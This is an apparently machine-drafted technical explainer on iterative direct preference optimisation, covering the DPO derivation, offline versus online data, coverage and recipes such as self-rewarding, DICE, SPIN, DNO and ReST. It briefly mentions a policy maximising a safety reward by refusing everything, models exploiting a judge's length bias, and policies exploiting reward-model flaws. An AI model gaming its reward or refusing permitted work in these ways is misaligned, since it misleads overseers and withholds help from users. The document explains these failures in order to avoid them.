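# Iterative DPO and offline learning within each round

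## Preference data, DPO and the meaning of offline learning

Iterative direct preference optimisation (iterative DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between its own answers. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a labeller picks the better ones, and the model trains on those preferences before it writes answers for the next round. The training step is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. DPO on its own trains on one fixed dataset. Researchers added the rounds because training soon makes the model's answers unlike those in the dataset, and the old preferences may be a poor guide to the new answers.

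The method belongs to a family called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual RLHF pipeline, developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers, then train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO merges the last two stages into one.

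Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the prompt $x$ is the situation, the whole response $y$ is the action, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ after $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, or word fragments, in the response. Treating a response as one action turns the task into a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because the only randomness between one token and the next is the model's own choice.

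### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred and a response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. The labeller may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

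To get from verdicts to something a computer can optimise, most of this literature assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

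Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, although a group of labellers with different tastes can easily produce them.

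Training a reward model under this assumption is ordinary classification. For each pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the model gives the winner a much higher score than the loser.

### Reward with a price on change

RLHF does not simply maximise reward. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood after the first stage:

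$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their distributions diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ weights this penalty against the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving away would increase the reward.

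Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it trained on, and without the penalty a policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety reward, which a model can maximise by refusing to answer anything.

The KL term is an average over responses from $\pi$ itself, so measuring the penalty directly requires fresh samples from the policy as it changes. PPO draws these samples, while DPO reformulates the objective algebraically so that it doesn't need them.

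### From the objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts by finding the best possible policy for a given reward function. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into one average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

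The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ be their total. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term is open to change, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled.

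A toy prompt with three possible responses makes the formula concrete.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

At $\beta = 1$, the mediocre response B is still the most common because the reference model generated C so rarely. Halving $\beta$ makes C the most common by a wide margin. A response with zero probability under the reference model would still have zero probability, whatever its reward.

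For a real model the formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ adds up terms for every string of text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between two rewards, so when this expression replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is a prediction of the labeller's verdict that contains only probabilities from language models. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and asking for the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most likely yields the DPO loss.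 For a single pair it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. It is the reward-model loss again, with $\hat r$ where the reward used to be. The quantity $\hat r$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Under mild assumptions the substitution costs no generality, since some policy's implicit reward can reproduce any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model.

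### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Logarithms of this size are normal because whole responses have tiny probabilities. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers $y_w$ is therefore 50%, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

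After some updates, the policy assigns a log-probability of −38 to the preferred response and −43 to the rejected one. The log ratios are now +2 and −5, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and the gap between them is 0.7. Since $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.668$, the loss has fallen to about 0.403.

Log probabilities of −43 and −48 would have given the same gap. Both responses, including the preferred one, would then be less likely than at the start, but the loss would still be 0.403 because it depends only on the gap.

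Each update raises the log probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Its strength is $\beta$ times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that $y_l$ is the better response. In the example, this probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. It would be 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by an implicit reward gap of 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

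DPO takes little compute because the model only has to assign probabilities to two existing responses, without generating any text. DPO also did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train a policy. In classic online learning, the policy acts, trains on the results and acts again. Classic off-policy learning also keeps acting, but it stores all experience in a buffer and trains on old and new entries together. In offline learning, another policy has collected the dataset once, and the learner may not act until training is over.

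An offline learner cannot explore, so it may have no way to discover good behaviour if the dataset contains no examples of it. A second difficulty, which Levine and colleagues consider more important in practice, is that a policy can only improve on the behaviour in the dataset by acting differently, and the dataset doesn't record what happens then. The result is distribution shift, where the learner trains on one distribution of actions and faces another when it acts.

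A 2011 result on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues illustrates how training on another policy's data can increase mistakes. A learner copies an expert through a task of $H$ steps and errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on situations like those in its training data. If the data came from another policy, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes has a term $H^2\varepsilon$. If the data came from the learner's own attempts, with the expert supplying the correct action each time, the term is $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 and 0.1. They differ because one mistake can lead the learner to a situation absent from the data, where it makes more mistakes.

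*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses "offline" for methods that draw no new samples from the learned policy during training. DPO in its original form is offline in this sense, and the paper analyses it as minimising a loss on a fixed set of preference pairs.

A separate pair of terms, on-policy and off-policy, describes which model wrote the responses. Data is on-policy if it comes from the current policy, and off-policy if it comes from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that DPO is off-policy even when the dataset comes from the model that training starts from. After the first weight update, the trained policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses, and the two continue to diverge.

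Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. An initial shift exists before training if a different model wrote the dataset, and a gradual shift builds up as the policy changes. To check that the initial shift is real, they took prompts for which GPT-2 Large had written responses and added responses from PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to the PaLM 2 S responses than to its own. This result is unsurprising, and the test does not measure the gradual shift, but initial shift is common in practice. It was also present in the first DPO experiments, where the summarisation preferences were over samples from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue data came from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. For the dialogue task, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the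 data.

### Coverage

The harm a shift does depends on whether the dataset still contains the responses that matter. The derivation of DPO does not address this. It finds the optimum among all possible responses, but the loss averages only over pairs in the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues note that the usual argument for DPO relies on previously unstated assumptions about the data.

Coverage is the name for what those assumptions demand. In its simplest form, which Song and colleagues use, a sampling policy $\mu$ covers a target policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

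$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

A small $C$ means that the responses the target policy would write appear reasonably often in the data. In the toy example with $\beta = 0.5$, the target writes response C 66% of the time and the reference model writes it 10% of the time, so data from the reference model covers the target with a constant of 6.6. If the target would write even one response that the sampling policy never writes, no finite constant exists.

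The optimal policy $\pi^*$ can give a response far more probability than the reference model does. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which can approach $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ if good responses are rare under the reference model, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 22,000. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) therefore permits a better policy but makes that policy harder to learn about from the reference model's samples.

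Definitions of coverage differ in how much they require. Global coverage bounds the probability ratio for every policy the training might produce. Local coverage bounds it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, which is a much milder condition. Agarwal and colleagues replace the ratio of probabilities with a ratio of errors. Under their definition, coverage is good if a policy whose log probabilities are nearly right on the dataset is also nearly right on the responses of the best policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares how widely the features of the responses vary under each policy. The resulting constant can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio, because a dataset can be informative about a response it does not contain if it contains similar ones.

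### Two things that "online" can mean

The word "online" is ambiguous in preference training because the data includes both responses and judgments of them, and either can be new while the other is old.

PPO is called both online and offline, depending on the definition. During its reinforcement learning stage, the policy keeps generating new responses and the reward model scores each one. But in the standard recipe, as Song and colleagues describe it, the reward model is trained once, on a fixed set of preferences, before that stage begins, and no person compares the new responses. Guo and colleagues call this stage online because a scorer is always available for whatever the policy generates. Xiong and colleagues call the same procedure "offline PPO" because it optimises against a fixed reward function.

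| Training scheme | Responses | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Old | Old labels |
| PPO with a reward model trained once | New | Old labels, extended by the reward model |
| PPO with repeated human labelling | New | New human labels at intervals |
| DPO with a language-model judge at every step | New | New labels from the judge |

PPO also involves a distribution shift, but it affects the reward model rather than the policy. The reward model is trained on one model's responses and then scores another's, which Guo and colleagues describe as the most common practice in RLHF.

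Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already tried this remedy, which they called online data collection. They paused PPO at intervals to collect human labels on samples from the current policy, and retrained the reward model 19 times over a run of two million episodes. Their schedule called for three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set to be collected by the halfway point of the run. The new labels were important for summarisation but made little difference on simpler tasks of writing in a given style. How much old labels hurt performance therefore seems to depend on the task.

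### Between offline and online

Many practical systems fall between a dataset that never changes and one that changes with every update. Older work on reinforcement learning called learning from a stored dataset "batch" learning. Levine and colleagues recount that this work distinguished a "pure" form, which uses a single dataset, from a "growing" form, which collects more data. In *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) describe the growing-batch setting as a series of rounds. A fixed policy collects a batch of data in each round, and the policy can change only between rounds. They add that exploration needs more care here than in fully online learning, because a bad policy collects a whole batch before anyone can correct it.

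Companies that train language models on human feedback have worked this way for practical reasons. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta, which repeated the RLHF process about once a week. In each round, paid workers talked to the newest model and supplied the next set of comparisons. For its Llama 2 models, Meta began with about 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets and kept them in the mixture throughout.

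Iterative DPO also alternates between collecting responses with a fixed model and training on the resulting batch. Some versions keep the earlier batches, while others discard them. Kim and colleagues call such methods "on-policy" but concede in a footnote that the methods are strictly "only partially online", since new data arrives in batches after each model update.

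## How one round of iterative DPO works

The name "iterative DPO" goes back to *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about a different loss function. Xu and colleagues found that their own loss worked better when the model wrote new responses after training and then trained on those too, so they gave DPO the same treatment. In its plainest form, a round has six steps:

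1. Choose a set of prompts. They need no existing responses or labels.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score every response with the labeller.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and discard the others. If the two scores are equal, drop the prompt.
5. Train the model on the pairs with the DPO loss.
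6. Make the resulting model the sampling policy for the next round.

All the sampling happens in step 2 and all the weight updates happen in step 5, so the pairs stay the same throughout training.

In the original experiment, the first round was ordinary DPO on 10,000 human comparisons. For the second, the model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, a reward model scored them, and training used the old and new pairs together. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs. Some of this modest gain may come from the extra prompts rather than from using newly generated responses.

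*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller recipe. It starts from a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on example answers and divides 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000. For each prompt, the model samples half of the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, which is less random. The paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Training makes two passes over the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate, or step size, of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate in the supervised stage. The reference model is the original fine-tuned model in every round, although other recipes replace it each round.

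Dong and colleagues tested the resulting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. By this measure, the starting model scored 10.2%, the model trained with ordinary DPO 22.5%, and the one trained with iterative DPO 31.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same as the starting model's or improved.

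This result depended heavily on the labeller as well as on fresh responses. With a different reward model, UltraRM-13B, the same loop reached only 20.7%, less than ordinary DPO. Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward raised the score to 38.1% and made the responses about 40% shorter, but performance on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Dong and colleagues note that they could reach a length-controlled win rate of almost 45%, but academic scores then dropped significantly. They used human evaluation on some randomly selected prompts to choose the model they presented.

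### One prompt through two rounds

Suppose one prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The scores and log probabilities in this example are invented.

| Round | Response | Invented score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: correct, but full of jargon | 0.4 | Discarded |
| 1 | B: correct and clear | 2.1 | Preferred |
| 1 | C: clear, with a small mistake | 1.2 | Discarded |
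| 1 | D: the sky reflects the sea | −0.8 | Rejected |
| 2 | E: clear, with a good everyday comparison | 2.9 | Preferred |
| 2 | F: much like B | 2.2 | Discarded |
| 2 | G: correct, but long-winded | 1.5 | Rejected |
| 2 | H: clear, but rather brief | 2.0 | Discarded |

In round 1, B is the preferred response and D is the rejected one. The DPO loss uses only which response scored higher, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would have produced the same training example. Suppose training raises the log probability of B from −52 to −49 and lowers that of D from −47 to −55. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the implicit rewards is $0.1 \times (3 + 8) = 1.1$. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers B rises from 50% to 75%, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.287.

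The model is now about 3,000 times less likely to write D, since $e^8 \approx 2981$, and similar mistakes have probably become rarer. When it answers the prompt again in round 2, its worst response is G, which would have come second in round 1. Training now has to separate a very good explanation from a decent one. More passes over the old pair would have taught the model little about this difference. But the new pair is useful only if the labeller can tell which response is better. The score gap between the best and worst responses has shrunk from 2.9 to 1.4, so a scoring error of the same size is now more likely to put the pair in the wrong order.

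### Reward models and self-judging

The best-known variants of the loop differ mainly in step 3. The most direct choice is a separate reward model, which Dong and colleagues used, and the model can be small. They report that the company Snorkel labelled its pairs with PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model that scores one response at a time needs only 16 evaluations to rank 16 responses, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

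Xiong and colleagues describe a more general version of the loop. Two policies, which may differ, each generate one response to a prompt, and the training data may include an older dataset as well as the pairs from all earlier rounds. They call training "online" only if it collects new human judgments during training, so Snorkel's whole procedure would count as offline.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example evaluations. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and then graded them itself, giving each response up to five points in total for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three grades for each response.

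Two rounds of DPO raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became a better judge, whereas a frozen reward model cannot improve. But it made no progress in mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mostly taught it to make better use of its existing knowledge. The loop was not entirely self-contained, because the researchers used comparisons of successive checkpoints by Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each round.

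A simplified case makes the role of existing knowledge clearer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is its log probability under the current model, and the current model is also the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

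With $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled. If a model gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 69% and 31% after one round. The round adds no outside information and only makes the likelier response more likely. This helps if the model's most likely responses tend to be its best ones. A model that grades answers against written criteria has more information to use, but it may still repeat its own errors.

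DPO offers another way for a model to label its own responses, because training leaves behind an implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this idea. It begins with a model that has already been through one round of DPO. To score a new response, DICE compares the response's log probability under the latest model with that under the previous one:

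$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|.$$

A response therefore scores well if the last round of training made it more likely. The second term penalises length, with $\alpha$ set so that preferred and rejected responses are about equally long on average. Without this penalty, the preferred responses were longer by 1,031 characters. Chen and colleagues also mixed in pairs from the original preference dataset, because they worried that a model trained only on pairs it had ranked itself would drift from what it first learned.

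Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr 7B rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a Llama 3 8B model from 18.2% to 27.6%. Much of the gain depended on the length penalty. After one round of training on only its own pairs, Zephyr reached 18.9% with the penalty but 13.3% with the plain implicit reward, barely above its starting point. Chen and colleagues also tried two more rounds of DPO on the original dataset, which lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% and raised Llama 3's slightly, to 21.0%.

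Researchers disagree about how well the implicit reward labels responses. On 500 pairs of responses from the DICE experiment, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward across several datasets and three base models. Both were equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average. Lin and colleagues then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B. The win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with a separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. The results may disagree because the prompts in these rounds differed from those used to train the rewards, whereas the DICE experiment took its prompts from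 the original dataset.

### Checking answers

On problems with a known answer, a program can replace the judge. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the dataset's. They added a human-written solution to the correct ones in case the model had found none, then formed ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution.

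Pang and colleagues also changed the training step. Since the DPO loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, they added a term that directly encourages the model to write the preferred response $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Dividing by the length $|y_w|$ stops long solutions from dominating. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$. Llama 2 70B initially solved 55.6% of the test problems. After one round, it solved 73.1% with this term and 61.8% without it. Later rounds with the term raised the score to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

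The gains shrink partly because the set of problems is fixed. Wrong solutions also become scarcer as the model improves, and each preference pair needs one. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

They also checked whether the later rounds helped only by supplying more pairs. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. The test isn't quite conclusive, because they doubled the number of pairs per problem but not necessarily the number of solutions used to make them.

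### Human text, teachers and general preferences

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labeller because it assumes that the human-written answer in a fine-tuning dataset is always better than the model's own. Each round therefore reuses the same preferred answers and generates only new rejected ones. This is convenient while the model is weak, but once the model begins to write better answers than the dataset contains, SPIN still marks them as worse.

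Other versions use a stronger model as a teacher. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, defines iterative DPO broadly enough to include rounds in which the current model builds its dataset by interacting with a teacher. The practical form of *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset and colleagues, 2024) also makes heavy use of a teacher.

The theory behind DNO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and so allows circular preferences. If response A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, a policy that always writes A will lose every time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each a third of the time wins half of its comparisons, on average, against any opponent. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no competing policy beats it more than half the time on average.

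To approach such an equilibrium, DNO defines the reward of a response as its chance of beating a response from the current policy:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}.$$

The update has the same form as the optimal policy from which DPO is derived, with the current policy as the reference and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. But the reward changes each round because the opponent changes. If every update were exact, the average of the policies would converge to the equilibrium.

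Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical version, which is much closer to the six-step loop. A language model rates several samples from the current policy and a teacher's answer. The dataset combines pairs whose ratings differ enough with some pairs from earlier rounds, and the policy is trained on it with ordinary DPO. They point out that the theory's guarantees do not apply to this procedure.

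Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of Mistral 7B from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o served as teacher, labeller and final judge, so the models may partly have learned its particular preferences. With other models as judges, the gains shrank to about 8 and 10 percentage points, which are probably fairer estimates.

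Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Leaving out the teacher's answers, leaving out the older pairs, or accepting only pairs in which the teacher won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of fresh samples per prompt from one to seven changed performance by at most 2.1 points. Much of this variant's success therefore comes from text that the current policy did not write, although the model also benefited from pairs in which its own answer beat the teacher's.

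### Typical settings

The table compares four of these recipes by labeller. Dong and colleagues use a reward model, Yuan and colleagues have the model judge its own responses, Chen and colleagues use the implicit reward, and Pang and colleagues use an answer checker.

| Labeller | Responses per prompt (K) | DPO rounds | Data per round | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 8 or 16 | 3 | 20,000 prompts | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
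| The model itself | 4 | 2 | 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 | 10⁻⁶, falling to 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Implicit reward | 16 | 2 | 9,600 pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Answer checker | 30 | 4 | 55,000–60,000 pairs | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

The peak learning rates differ by no more than a factor of two, but the number of responses per prompt and the amount of data per round vary widely. None of the recipes runs for more than four rounds. Chen and colleagues report that their models did not keep improving after three rounds, which they consider an open problem for methods without an outside labeller.

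### ReST and ReST-EM

A related family of methods also alternates between sampling and training, but trains only on good responses. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as growing-batch reinforcement learning. In a "Grow" step, the current policy generates many responses and a reward model scores them. In several "Improve" steps that follow, the policy trains on the responses that score above a threshold. The threshold rises each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9, so the policy trains on fewer and better responses without generating new ones.

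Separating sampling from training saves money, because sampling from a large model is expensive and each batch is used several times. It also lets developers inspect the data before training, which can reveal whether the policy has begun to exploit flaws in the reward model.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. On a German-to-English benchmark, one Grow step and four Improve steps reached an average reward of 77.8 from 16 million samples, compared with 71.6 for PPO from 24 million. Adding a second Grow step, with three Improve steps after each, raised ReST's average reward to 83.1 from 32 million samples. Offline training on a batch can thus outperform training on a continuous flow of new samples, at least by average reward. This measure somewhat favors ReST because the same reward model selected its training data, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations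 to those of a model trained only with supervised learning.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified the method for problems with answers that a program can check. Their version, ReST-EM, takes its name from expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. The target here is

$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

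If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns to imitate the current policy's correct solutions. Singh and colleagues say the sampling policy stays fixed while the model trains, and that this is the key difference from standard reinforcement learning, where the latest policy collects the data.

In each round they sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. They restarted training from the base model each time, which preserved its performance on other tasks better than continuing from the previous round. Three rounds took Google's PaLM 2-L to 41.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while a single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%. This is stronger evidence that multiple rounds help than the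 test by Pang and colleagues, because the single round used more solutions, but the difference is small and comes from one run. On programming, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model had begun to overfit the 2,342 training problems.

ReST-EM discards wrong solutions, whereas DPO uses them as rejected responses. When Pang and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, imitating correct solutions for one round gave 65.2% accuracy, while training on pairs with the additional likelihood term gave 73.1%. They found that imitation also made wrong solutions more likely, perhaps because right and wrong solutions share much of their wording.

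*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The paper applies ReST to groups of cooperating models. To guard against lucky guesses, its version first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward, and only then selects individual examples to imitate.

### Rounds in commercial training

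Companies were training in rounds with PPO before iterative DPO had a name. For Llama 2, Meta added about 1.4 million new comparisons to the 1.5 million it started with, according to Xiong and colleagues. Meta varied the sampling temperature to get different responses to the same prompt, while Anthropic took the two responses from versions of Claude saved at different points in training. Meta also combined PPO with fine-tuning on the best of several samples, a step much like ReST.

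One dataset was not enough, probably because the policy moves too far from the starting model during training. Xiong and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's published measurements, the KL divergence between Anthropic's policy and its starting model could exceed 25. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained policy is about 70 billion times more likely than it was at the start, so comparisons of the starting model's responses would contain almost nothing like it.

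Outsiders have found such training hard to reproduce because neither company released all of its data and methods, which is partly why Dong and colleagues wrote their recipe. Their paper lists Llama 3 8B Instruct as trained with a combination of best-sample selection, DPO and PPO, so by 2024 Meta was no longer relying on a single method.

Researchers have since moved towards shorter gaps between sampling and training. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), iterative DPO gave much stronger results than offline DPO, and fully online versions followed. Researchers also began using online reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers for mathematics and similar tasks.

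Separate batches can still be useful in this setting. *ReST-RL* (2025) adds a preliminary sampling stage to GRPO, an online algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The model first generates a large batch of solutions, and a filter turns them into better training data for the online stage. Even counting the extra sampling, this took less time and computing power in the long run than GRPO alone, since many machines can generate the first batch in parallel.

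## Why each round is still offline learning

Iterative DPO collects new data between rounds but not during them, so each round is offline in Agarwal and colleagues' sense. Training within a round does not account for how the model's outputs have changed since sampling stopped.

### A loss averaged over old samples

Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of the preference pairs that the sampling policy and the labeller produce in round $t$. The loss for the round is then

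$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\rho_t(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The trained weights $\theta$ appear only inside the brackets, so changing them changes the loss on each pair but not which pairs are averaged. In the RLHF objective from which DPO derives, the average is over responses from the policy being trained, so changing the policy also changes which responses are averaged.

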